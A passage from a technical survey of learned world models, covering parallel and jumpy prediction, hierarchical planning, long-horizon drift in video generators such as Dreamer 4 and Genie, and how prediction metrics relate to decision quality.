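*Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the consistency problem and also tests planning. Its model predicts ten future latent states in one pass. The model first creates a separate internal representation for each future state, based on the current latent state and the actions up to that step. A transformer then updates each representation using the earlier ones, before the model outputs the ten states.

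Within these ten steps, the model never takes a predicted state as input, so errors can't spread that way, though they can still spread between its internal representations. To predict further ahead, the model has to start the next group of ten from its own predictions, and part of its training prepares it for this.

The researchers built the method into LeWorldModel, keeping its encoder fixed. They compared it with the original step-by-step version and with Fast-LeWM, which also predicts in parallel but does not link the future states to each other. Each model step covered five environment steps. The agent planned once, using a sampling-based search, then carried out all 50 environment steps without new observations. This test is harder than the Push-T test in which LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended at the goal.

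| Task | LeWorldModel | Fast-LeWM | Parallel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | 29 | 35 | 39 |
| Push-T | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Two rooms | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| Two-jointed arm | 64 | 35 | 97 |

The parallel model did best on all four tasks, but its prediction accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the gain. On Push-T, its average prediction error over the ten steps was half of LeWorldModel's, yet it scored less than two percentage points higher. On the cube task, part of its lead came from a different rule for scoring plans, and the lead shrank from 11 points to 4 when both models used the simple distance to the goal.

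The results also depended on the planner. With GRASP, a gradient-based planner that treats intermediate states as adjustable variables, the parallel model ended at the goal in under 1% of trials with the two-jointed arm, compared with 11% for LeWorldModel.

The speed gain was more consistent. Finding a ten-step plan took 375 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,235 for LeWorldModel, so planning was 3.3 times as fast.

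Feng and colleagues also let the parallel model replan after every five environment steps. With the same scoring rule, success on Push-T rose from 27% to 49%, a far larger gain than changing the model had produced. Success in the two rooms stayed at 55%. They did not test the step-by-step model with replanning, so it is unclear how much of the parallel model's advantage would remain if both models replanned.

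### Predicting where the agent will be, but not when

A *gamma-model* jumps ahead without a fixed number of steps. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, trained such models to predict the discounted distribution of all the states that a policy π will visit:

$$\mu(s \mid s_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\,p(s_{t+k}=s \mid s_t,a_t,\pi)$$

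The gamma-model predicts the state in which a process would stop if the policy kept acting and the process had probability 1 − γ of stopping after each step. With γ = 0.99, the process stops after 100 steps on average. A one-step model would need a 299-step rollout to cover 95% of the same distribution.

The agent estimates the policy's value by drawing states from the model, averaging their rewards and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 and the agent scores in 2% of the sampled Pong states and loses a point in 1%, the value is (0.02 − 0.01) × 100 = 1. The agent can reuse the same samples for any other reward that depends on the state.

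The model learns by bootstrapping. With probability 1 − γ, the training target is the recorded next state. Otherwise, it is a state the model generates starting from that next state. Errors in the model therefore enter its own targets, as they do with a bootstrapped value function, so they still compound, but during training instead of during the rollout.

In its first control tests, the gamma-model predicted only five steps ahead on average, and a value function estimated the rewards beyond that. The agent learned about twice as fast as SAC on tasks without images.

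Earlier gamma-models struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) improved them with *flow matching*, which turns random noise into a sample by moving it along a learned velocity field. The paper's best method learns from both the samples and the velocities of an older version of the model, which makes training less noisy. On walking tasks with γ = 0.99, its squared error in the estimated value was 28, compared with 225 for a simpler flow-based method and 3,691 for a generative adversarial network, one of the two model types used for gamma-models in 2020.

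Farebrother and colleagues then used the model to choose between policies. At each step, the agent sampled 128 future states for each of 256 policies and followed the best policy. This raised the average return by about 30% over the starting policy for the task.

A gamma-model's samples don't show when the agent will reach a state or in what order it will visit several states. The model can predict that a robot will sometimes hold a key and sometimes stand at a door, but not whether it will pick up the key before reaching the door. The model also covers only the policies it has learned about, so it can't evaluate an arbitrary sequence of actions.

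*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) partly removes this restriction by predicting the results of many existing policies over a range of horizons, then planning a sequence of them. This method did better than planning over individual actions, especially on long tasks, but the paper leaves learned latent spaces to future work.

A model can avoid bootstrapping if the recordings are long enough. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) points out that a model can learn directly from the future states in each recording. But this model then predicts the behaviour of whoever collected the data, and can't combine the start of one recording with the end of another.

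### Coarse steps for the plan, fine steps for the movement

A hierarchical planner uses long jumps to choose a route and short steps to follow it. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains two models that share a latent space. The fine model predicts the effect of individual actions, while the coarse model predicts the effect of a *macro-action*, a short code that summarizes a sequence of actions. The planner first searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. It takes the first latent state the coarse model predicts on that route as a subgoal, then uses the fine model to search for actions that reach it. The agent then acts, observes and plans again.

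In tests on recordings of real robots, the fine model was more accurate for predictions up to one second ahead, but a single jump by the coarse model was better beyond 1.5 seconds. The fine model needed up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead.

In Push-T, adding the hierarchy to DINO-WM raised success from 84% to 89% for goals 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away. A larger model without the hierarchy did not match these results.

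Given a single goal image, V-JEPA 2's planner never got a real robot arm to pick up a cup and put it in the right place. With the hierarchy, it succeeded in 70% of 50 trials. The arm first has to move further from the goal image, and a planner that looks only a short way ahead rejects those movements. This was probably a bigger obstacle than compounding error.

*H-JEPA* (2026) gives each level its own latent space, so the higher levels can leave out more detail. In a maze task with a four-legged robot and image observations, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning.

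A coarse model can leave out details that matter. Many of the robot arm's remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, which suggests that its subgoals were too imprecise to guide the gripper.

Predicting a long jump also means fixing the agent's actions in advance. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from one of two closed cupboards. It could look in the first and go to the second only if the first is empty. A coarse model that predicts the result of a fixed action sequence can't represent this plan if opening the door and choosing where to go next fall within the same jump. The robot can still replan after it sees the empty shelf, but the original search will have undervalued looking inside because it didn't account for the robot acting on what it saw.

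## How long can models that generate every frame stay accurate?

A person playing inside a generated game needs every frame, as does a policy that chooses each action from the latest image. A model that jumps 100 steps ahead can't provide this. Each frame also has to reflect the action just taken, so a model for these uses has to generate each frame from its own earlier ones, often 20 times a second. Some generators now do this for a minute or more in varied scenes and for over ten minutes in simple ones, but a long video can still fail in some ways.

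Suppose a player in a generated house sees a red door, looks away for 20 seconds, then turns back and presses the key that opens it. This tests three things: whether the image is still sharp (*picture stability*), whether the door is still there and still red (*scene memory*), and whether the door opens (*correct response to the action*). A model that replaced the door with a sharp, realistic window would pass only the first test. Drift can cause failures in all three, but many automatic video scores measure only picture quality.

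### Training on the model's own outputs

One old way to reduce the mismatch between real training frames and generated rollout frames is to add generated frames to the training data. Talvitie's *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014) introduced one version, called hallucinated replay. It rolls the model forward alongside a recording, using the recorded actions, and trains the model to predict the real next frame from its own predicted frame. If the model places the ball in Pong two pixels too low, the target is still the ball's correct next position, so the model learns to correct the error.

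*Scheduled sampling*, which Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed in 2015 for text and other sequences, randomly gives the model either the real previous item or its own prediction at each step of a training sequence. The model rarely receives its own predictions at first, but receives them more often as it improves. Tang and colleagues trained their robot model in much the same way.

Both methods reduce distribution shift because the model trains on the kind of input it will produce. But when the future is random, the model can learn false transitions. Suppose the ball hits a peg and bounces left in the recording, while the model samples a bounce to the right, which was just as likely. The next training example then has the ball on the right in the input and on the left in the target. The loss penalizes a reasonable guess, and the model learns that balls sometimes jump sideways. Talvitie's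 later guarantees for this kind of training apply to deterministic environments.

Generating the training inputs is also slow, especially for a diffusion model that needs dozens of passes per frame.

### Adding noise to past frames

A method that needs less compute imitates the model's mistakes instead of generating them. It adds random noise to the past frames during training and has the model predict a clean next frame.

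A model trained only on perfect frames can copy fine detail from the last frame, because that detail is always right. In a rollout, it also copies the flaws in its own frames. If the past frames are noisy during training, copying produces a noisy picture, so the model has to rebuild the detail from larger shapes and from what it has learned about how such scenes look. It then tends to clean up small flaws in generated frames too, which lowers L in the error bound for small errors that resemble noise.

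This training can leave other errors uncorrected. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at each pixel of an 84 by 84 frame, and a generated frame is 0.03 too bright everywhere. At any single pixel, the noise hides the error. Averaging over all 7,056 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.001, so the extra brightness stands out. Nothing in this training teaches the model to correct it, and the model may pass it on to later frames and add to it. The same is true of a sharp ball in the wrong place.

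Language models also generate from their own earlier output, but errors accumulate much less in them. The blog post *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, by a researcher who worked on the video generator FramePack, suggests two reasons. First, a language model always outputs a valid token, so it never has to continue from a slightly corrupted one, whereas small pixel errors in video can grow into blur, oversaturation and broken shapes. Second, language models have trained on so much text that they can continue sensibly even from gibberish.

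### Diffusion forcing

Many video generators add the same amount of noise to every frame of a clip and learn to remove it from all the frames together. This fixes the length of the clip, and a player can't influence the later frames after seeing the earlier ones. *Diffusion forcing*, which Boyuan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each frame its own noise level instead.

Write $z^i$ for frame i (or its latent state), $\epsilon^i$ for random noise, and $\tau_i$ for the frame's signal level, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean frame. Training works as follows:

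1. Take a recorded sequence of frames and actions.
2. Draw a separate signal level for each frame and mix in the noise: $\tilde{z}^i = (1-\tau_i)\,\epsilon^i + \tau_i\,z^i$.
3. Give the model the noisy frames, their signal levels and the actions. For each frame, the model predicts the clean version from that frame and the earlier ones.
4. Add up the errors over all frames.

To generate video, the model keeps the past frames clean or nearly clean, starts the next frame as pure noise, and removes the noise over several passes. It then adds the finished frame to the past frames and repeats the process for as long as needed.

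The model learns to remove noise from each training frame, and that frame also serves as history for later ones, so the model learns to work from histories at every noise level. This makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own frames, but the flaws it sees in training are still artificial. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a Minecraft model trained with plain diffusion forcing produced coherent frames at first, but its picture had collapsed by about 300 frames, or 15 seconds.

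### Self-forcing

*Self-forcing*, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, returns to training on the model's own outputs but no longer uses the recorded next frame as the target. The generator first produces a short video in chunks, building each chunk on its own earlier ones, as it will in use. Two other networks then assess the video. One is a teacher, a video model that has learned what real videos look like, and the other keeps learning what the generator's videos look like. Each network estimates which small changes would make the video more typical of what it has learned, and training uses the difference between the two estimates to make the generator more like the teacher.

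If the generated ball bounces right, the teacher scores only how plausible the video is, regardless of what the ball did in any recording. Self-forcing can therefore train the generator to handle its own mistakes without penalizing valid alternatives. But a plausible video isn't necessarily what the real environment would have produced.

The main limitation is the length of the training rollouts. *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models* notes that the original rollouts lasted only about five seconds, and that errors after 30 seconds may look quite different from errors after five. A teacher model that handles only five seconds at a time can't evaluate anything longer either.

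*Cycle-World* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with VBench, a set of automatic scores for generated video. The original self-forcing model's total score fell from 84.3 on 5-second videos to 71.9 on 60-second ones. LongLive is the same size and builds on self-forcing but also trains on long sequences, and its score fell only from 83.7 to 82.6.

### Inside Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap built Dreamer 4 on diffusion forcing (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). They trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, recorded at 20 frames a second with every mouse movement and key press. Dreamer 4 compresses each frame into 256 tokens, each made up of continuous numbers, and predicts the next frame's tokens.

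A standard diffusion model of this type predicts a *velocity*, the clean frame minus the noise, $v = z - \epsilon$. Because the velocity contains the noise, the network has to output a lot of fine, random detail. Hafner and colleagues suspect that small mistakes in this detail build up from frame to frame. Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame directly, and its loss measures the error in that frame. The two possible losses are related by

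$$\|\hat{z} - z\|^2 = (1-\tau)^2\,\|\hat{v} - v\|^2$$

When a frame is 90% clean, an error in the predicted clean frame adds 100 times as much to the velocity loss as to the clean-frame loss. Switching to the clean-frame loss therefore shifts the emphasis towards noisier frames. But the model learns little from frames that are almost pure noise, because the best prediction for them is close to an average over the data. Hafner and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by a weight that rises from 0.1 for pure noise to 1 for a clean frame.

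The starting version also needed 64 sampling passes per frame, far too many for live play. Dreamer 4 reduces this to four with a *shortcut model*, which receives the size of each denoising step as an input and learns to make one large step end where two half-sized steps would.

The table shows the results as the researchers added one change after another. Speed is in frames per second on one H100 graphics processor. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares the statistics of neural network features from generated and real clips, and lower is better.

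| Version | Speed | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion forcing, 64 passes | 0.8 | 306 |
| Four passes | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut model | 9.1 | 329 |
| Predicts the clean frame | 9.1 | 326 |
| Loss on the clean frame | 9.1 | 151 |
| Less weight on noisy frames | 9.1 | 102 |
| More efficient training and network | 28.9 | 91 |
| 256 tokens per frame instead of 64 | 21.4 | 57 |

Changing only the network's output made almost no difference, but changing the loss as well brought a large improvement. In the finished design, going back to velocities for both the output and the loss would raise the FVD from 57 to 124. Every version trained for 48 hours, so the more efficient ones also had time for more training steps.

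During play, Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the past frames before each prediction. The paper gives their signal level as 0.1, which would be almost pure noise on the paper's own scale, but it also calls the corruption slight, so the intended value is probably 10% noise. The table doesn't include a separate test of this step, so its contribution is unknown.

The FVD scores are evidence that the picture stays stable for about 20 seconds. Hafner and colleagues generated 1,024 videos of that length but cut them into pieces of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, before comparing them with real ones. The FVD would rise if the videos became blurry towards the end, but it might not rise if a house disappeared while the player looked away.

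### Playing inside the model

Hafner and colleagues tested how well Dreamer 4 and several rival models respond to actions by having a person try 16 tasks inside each one. Each attempt started from a single image. The tasks included building a wall, riding a boat, fighting monsters, and looking away from an object and back. The player could complete 14 of them in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the best rival, the large version of Oasis. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model would fill in a large structure that the player hadn't built.

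This is better evidence than the FVD of correct responses, though 16 tasks is a small number. Dreamer 4 still made mistakes with the player's inventory, where items were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

The model learned the immediate effects of actions from surprisingly few examples. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but gave them the mouse and keyboard data for only part of it. With 100 hours of action data, one measure of accuracy improved 85% as much as with the full 2,541 hours, and another improved just as much. The researchers measured this over only 16 predicted frames, so the result doesn't show that the model could follow the effects of actions for long.

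### Finding diamonds without playing the game

Hafner and colleagues also used Dreamer 4 to train an agent that never played the real game before its final test, which was to find a diamond. This takes an experienced human about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent first learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards for 20 smaller tasks, such as mining iron ore. It then practised in the model's rollouts, which started from recorded situations. During this practice, a penalty kept the policy close to the imitation policy, which limited how far it could stray into actions whose results the model predicts badly.

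The table gives the percentage of 1,000 hour-long test games in which each agent reached three milestones. Gemma 3 is a general model trained on text and images.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Imitation starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Imitation starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| The same, after imagination training | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

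Learning to predict video was already good preparation for imitation. Imagination training then helped most on the harder milestones. It also shortened the average time to an iron pickaxe, among successful games, from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamond rate is based on only seven games, so the iron pickaxe result is stronger evidence that practising in the model helped.

None of this requires a 20-minute rollout. A value function estimated the rewards beyond the end of each imagined rollout, whose length Hafner and colleagues do not state. The discount factor, the same as DreamerV3's, gives an effective horizon of about 17 seconds of play here. In the test games, the agent also received its small tasks one at a time from a fixed list of 25 instructions, starting with logs and ending with diamonds. The result shows that the model's responses were accurate enough to improve a policy on short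 tasks, which the list then joined into a long one.

### Why does the picture collapse?

Chen and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network. They measured the *effective rank* of its internal features, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variation along direction i, measured by singular values, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

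The effective rank is 4 when four directions are equally important, and about 1.2 when one direction accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each.

In the Minecraft videos, the effective rank dropped sharply at about the same frame as the picture collapsed. Chen and colleagues suspect the model had learned to copy neighbouring frames, a shortcut that works when little changes but leaves less information in the features. So they added a penalty that spreads the features out, one version of which was the same kind that LeWorldModel uses to keep its features from collapsing.

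On one-minute videos, the LeWorldModel-style penalty raised VBench's image-quality score from 44 to 70, and another penalty raised it to 72. Keeping one clean frame in the model's input as an anchor barely helped. Collecting the model's errors and adding them to the training data also barely helped, though that method was not intended for this type of generator.

It is less clear that the falling rank causes the drift. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to raise its effective rank directly, its image-quality score was 37, lower than the unmodified model's. The drift could instead cause the fall in rank, since a picture that has turned into a uniform glare gives the network less to represent. The scores also measure only how the frames look. The model received just 20 frames at a time, about one second of video, so it could hardly have retained a scene. Nobody checked whether the videos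 followed the player's actions.

More training alone did not solve the problem. The effective rank peaked after about 10% of the data and then declined. Chen and colleagues conclude that more data cannot fix drift, but they compared saved versions of the model from a single run, so the amount of data and the number of training steps increased together. All the data also came from one game. *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models* is more hopeful about scale, noting that the largest commercial generators drift much later and that FramePack drifted less on common scenes such as a walk through a city. These are a researcher's observations, not results from a controlled test. Both accounts could be right if the variety of the training data matters more than the quantity.

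### Checking each step backwards

To try to reduce drift, Su and colleagues' Cycle-World adds a second network that takes a newly generated chunk of video and predicts the chunk before it. If an object has vanished from the new chunk, the reverse network will probably reconstruct the earlier one poorly, and the resulting loss trains the generator to avoid such changes. The reverse network can also correct a chunk while the generator is still removing noise from it.

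Let $e_n$ be the error in chunk n, $d_n$ the mismatch between the previous generated chunk and its reconstruction, and $\epsilon_R$ the reverse network's own error on real video. Su and colleagues prove that

$$e_n \le C\,(d_n + e_{n-1} + \epsilon_R)$$

Here C limits how different two chunks can be when their reconstructions are similar. Training reduces $d_n$, but the old error remains in the bound because the comparison is with the previous *generated* chunk. If that chunk already shows the wrong room, a consistent next chunk will show it too. When C is greater than 1, the bound still grows exponentially.

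The proof also assumes that the past can be worked out from the present, which isn't true for some ordinary events. For example, a marble lying at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled down any side.

On 60-second videos, Cycle-World's total VBench score was 82.9, compared with 82.6 for LongLive, the model it started from. Most of the improvement over the original self-forcing model therefore came from LongLive's training on longer sequences. The reverse network had a larger effect on an automatic rating of physical plausibility, which rose from 59 to 71. Text prompts steered these videos, so the results measure whether the picture stays stable and plausible, but they don't measure how well the model responds to a player's or robot's actions.

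### What the model can remember

A generator with no other memory can use only the frames still in its input, called the *context*. Dreamer 4's context is 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, six times as long as Oasis's. If a player looks away from a house for longer than that, Dreamer 4 has to fill in what was there without having seen it, unless the frames still in the context contain clues.

Longer contexts take more computation. At 256 tokens per frame, 9.6 seconds of Minecraft takes 49,152 tokens, and a minute would take 307,200. Dreamer 4 reduces this computation by comparing different moments in only one of every four network layers. Its training sequences also have to be longer than the context, because a model that always had the start of a recording in its input during training could fail once that start dropped out.

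Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a user can explore, and Genie 3 remembers them for longer than Genie 2 did. Genie 2, from late 2024, retained the out-of-view parts of a scene for about 10 seconds, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Genie 3, from August 2025, can use details from up to a minute earlier when generating each frame, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. A keynote abstract, NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, describes consistency over "minutes of continuous interaction" at 24 frames a second. The two figures are compatible because a scene can stay consistent for longer than the memory lasts if the user keeps returning to the same places.

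Genie 4 came out in October 2026, and sources disagree about how long it runs. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives "around a minute of continuous interaction", but *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites The Verge for a maximum of two minutes, twice the limit of Genie 3's trial version.

The figures probably describe different stages of the release. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that only selected testers had access at launch. Google opened the model to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, as announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026). The Google DeepMind page already mentions those subscribers, so its one-minute limit is the better guide to what the public can use now. Genie 3 had a similar gap, with the research model described as running for minutes while the trial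 allowed only one. However, Google DeepMind does not explain the difference between the Genie 4 figures, and both are session limits, not measurements of accuracy.

According to the page, visual details and objects can shift or drift even within a minute. This becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around the scene. Google's Gemini models give Genie 4 some help by planning events while the video model generates the frames. For example, if a stove catches fire, smoke and then sprinklers should follow. Such a plan can keep the sequence of events coherent without preserving the exact position of every object.

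There is less evidence that the Genie models respond correctly to detailed actions. Hafner and colleagues could not include Genie 3 in their Minecraft test because it accepted only camera movements and a single general "interact" button. Google DeepMind says that complex interactions between users, other characters and shared environments are an open research problem for Genie 4.

### Ten minutes on a tabletop

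The longest run comes from a much simpler setting. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate small world model for each of several tabletop robot-arm tasks, including grasping a mug, threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. For each real task, recording about 600 episodes of 200 steps took one person around six hours.

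The simulator predicts compressed images and adds a little noise to earlier ones during training. Wang and colleagues consider this noise essential for long rollouts. The simulator ran stably for more than 10 minutes at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card.

That figure describes the stability of the picture. To measure accuracy, the researchers gave the model the actions from real recordings and compared its frames with the real ones over 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds. Its mean squared pixel error was 0.005, compared with 0.012 for the next best model, a community reimplementation of Dreamer 4. Because both videos follow the same actions, this comparison tests whether the model responds to them correctly, which FVD alone does not. However, pixel error gives little weight to small objects.

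Wang and colleagues also compared robot policies' performance in the simulator and in reality. They tested four types of policy, saved at various stages of training, from 20 starting positions per task. The correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 on the four tasks, although simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on three. The trials lasted 200 steps, or 600 for pushing a T-shaped block, so they are evidence that the simulator responds correctly for roughly 20 to 60 seconds.

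People could also teach a robot by controlling a generated image of it. A policy called Diffusion Policy scored 87.9% on real tasks after learning from 100 demonstrations made this way, and 90.3% after learning from 100 real ones. The gap was larger for π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, which scored 73.1% with generated demonstrations and 88.8% with real ones. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the two kinds of data as comparable.

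Simulating this table for ten minutes is less than ten times as hard as simulating a Genie 4 world for one minute. The images measured only 128 by 128 pixels, the team restricted the robot's movements in some tasks, and each model had to learn only one small scene. Most of that scene stayed in view, so the model could correct its estimate of the scene from the latest frames and needed little memory of earlier ones.

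## Does a better-looking prediction lead to better decisions?

The tabletop simulator was useful mainly because robot policies scored about as well in it as they did on the real table. Most papers on world models instead report how closely the generated frames resemble real ones, which is easier to measure. But an agent's choice may depend on only a few pixels, so nearly perfect frames can still lead it to the wrong action. Planning and policy training also tend to select actions that look good because of the model's mistakes.

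### What the common scores measure

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error, PSNR | Each predicted pixel with the true one | Small objects |
| LPIPS | A neural network's features for the predicted and true frames | Details that barely affect those features |
| FID, FVD | Statistics of many generated and real frames (FID) or clips (FVD) | Whether an action had the right effect |
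| Image-quality and aesthetic predictors | Nothing; they estimate how people would rate the picture | Whether the prediction is correct |
| Task success | Results of agents that use different models, or none | Which part of the agent caused the result |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, with higher scores meaning less error. Task success measures decisions most directly, but it also depends on the planner, the reward estimates and the policy the agent started with. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that many papers combine video scores with the final policy's success, which only partly isolates the world model's contribution.

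### A sharper picture and a worse move

Suppose an 84-by-84-pixel Pong frame is black except for the paddles and a white 2-by-2-pixel ball. The ball is about to arrive near the top of the agent's side, and the agent must choose whether to move up or down. One model predicts a perfectly sharp frame but puts the ball near the bottom. Another puts the ball in the right place but makes the black background slightly grey, with a brightness of 0.04.

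| Predicted frame | Summed squared error | PSNR | Agent's move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, ball near the bottom | 8 | 29.5 | Down | Loses the point |
| Greyish, ball near the top | 11.3 | 28.0 | Up | Returns the ball |

The sharp model has the lower pixel error but leads to the worse action. It would probably score better on FID too, because real games contain plenty of frames with the ball near the bottom. FID compares collections of frames, so it doesn't measure whether the ball is in the right place in this one.

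### Objective mismatch

A dynamics model usually learns to give the recorded next states a high probability, or likelihood, but the agent uses it to collect reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 models of a running robot, then compared each model's likelihood with the reward a planner earned with it.

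Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert control tended to lead to more reward. This relationship weakened as the test data covered more of the possible states, and data from the whole state space showed no clear trend. A model can be accurate in states that a good controller never visits, and that accuracy does not improve its decisions.

Lambert and colleagues then searched for changes to a good model of the pole that would make the planner do worse without lowering the model's likelihood. They changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that a model can have a high likelihood and still lead to poor planning. Because they searched for such a model deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

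They also tried giving more weight to transitions near the best trajectory. This helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Training only on points very close to that trajectory made control worse, because the model was unreliable as soon as the agent strayed from the trajectory. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many other remedies. Value equivalence is one way to bring the two objectives closer.

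### Why an optimizer finds the model's mistakes

Model exploitation makes the problem worse, because a planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate is more likely than a random one to be too high. Suppose all the candidate plans are equally good in reality, and the model's estimate for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will then be too high by an average of 1.5 points with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

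The planner loses no reward in this example because all the plans are equally good. Now suppose the model predicts the value of 999 plans exactly but overestimates one worthless plan by 10 points. Its average error is only 0.01 points. If the best plan is worth 5 points, a planner that compares all 1,000 will choose the worthless one and lose 5 points, which is 500 times the average error.

Testing the model on recorded data may not reveal this problem. The overrated plan could involve actions that nobody took while collecting the data, so even a large error in predicting its outcome would not change the average error on held-out recordings. Policy training can search even more thoroughly than a planner, because every update moves the policy towards whatever the model overrates, as happened when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a learned model of Doom.

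An agent that also acts in the real environment can correct such mistakes, but the search then finds others, so the model has to keep learning along with the policy.

### A walker on slippery ground

A rollout can also look normal while missing a physical change that matters. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged body walk, then varied the ground's friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. The policy earned a reward of about 650 at 0.5 times normal friction, but only about 200 at 0.1 times.

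For each of 13 friction levels, the researchers gave the world model five observations from the simulator and had it predict the rest of a 64-step (1.6-second) sequence. They measured how much the body's vertical motion departed from constant speed at each time step. Footfalls cause such departures, and slipping changes them. According to the fitted trends, a tenfold drop in friction raised this measure by about 66% in the simulator but only 2% in the model's rollouts, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Models from two more training runs also showed no clear trend.

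The original model had trained at only one friction level, so it could not learn the effects of slippery ground. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another agent with randomly varied friction. The new model's rollouts still showed no trend, while the simulator's did. However, the simulator's trend was weaker with the new policy, and the difference in trend between the model and the simulator was no longer statistically clear.

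Five observations cover only an eighth of a second, less than one stride, so they may not reveal how slippery the ground is. A longer starting sequence might have produced different rollouts. The study also tested only one task, and the model received joint readings instead of images, so poor image prediction did not cause the missing friction effect.

### When nothing moves

A model can score well by predicting that nothing changes. *ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tests this with programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language, where running the program gives the exact result of any action. In one fruit-catching game, pressing an arrow key changes 6 of the 496 values that describe the game. Copying the current state as the prediction is therefore 98.8% accurate but misses all 6 changes.

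Lin and Zhang instead give a prediction credit only for the changed values it gets right. They tested seven leading language models as world models. On simple generated programs, the best score was 30.0% with the program hidden and 55.4% with it visible, though this test had only 17 cases. Every model scored zero on programs from real users when the code was hidden. Over longer action sequences, accuracy on hidden values fell about twice as fast as accuracy on the state as a whole.

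These models predicted lists of values, so *ScratchWorld* doesn't test whether attractive video leads to good decisions. But some video scores have the same weakness. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of generated robot videos from more than 100 teams. Models whose videos had more consistent backgrounds tended to get worse ratings (correlation −0.45). One reason is that a static video has a perfectly consistent background, even though it ignores every action.

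Other visual scores in the same study agreed much better with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.88 for a measure of whether objects kept their appearance, and it averaged 0.78 for visual fidelity scores. Part of this agreement is built in, because raters gave two points for predicting the task's real outcome and one for good visual quality.

The length of the test also matters, because the model that scores best on a short clip may be a poor choice for a longer task. Among five video models without added memory, SVD had the best FID over the first eight seconds (143) but the worst over the next eight (381).

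### Letting an agent use the video

In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured task success directly. Their agent proposes several plans, and a video model generates what the agent would see after each one. The agent scores the results, carries out the best plan or its first part, and looks again. The four simulated tasks were to identify a partly hidden object, find the place shown in a photo, answer questions about a building, and move objects with a robot arm.

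The table shows results for two video models, SVD and Wan2.1, before and after extra training on recordings that included actions. Wan2.1 has about nine times as many parameters as SVD. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for question answering, which has its own score.

| Video model | Recognition | Navigation | Questions | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 35.4 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
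| SVD | 57.7 | 40.3 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
| SVD, trained on actions | 61.0 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3 | 38.2 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| Wan2.1, trained on actions | 62.6 | 45.1 | 48.2 | not reported |

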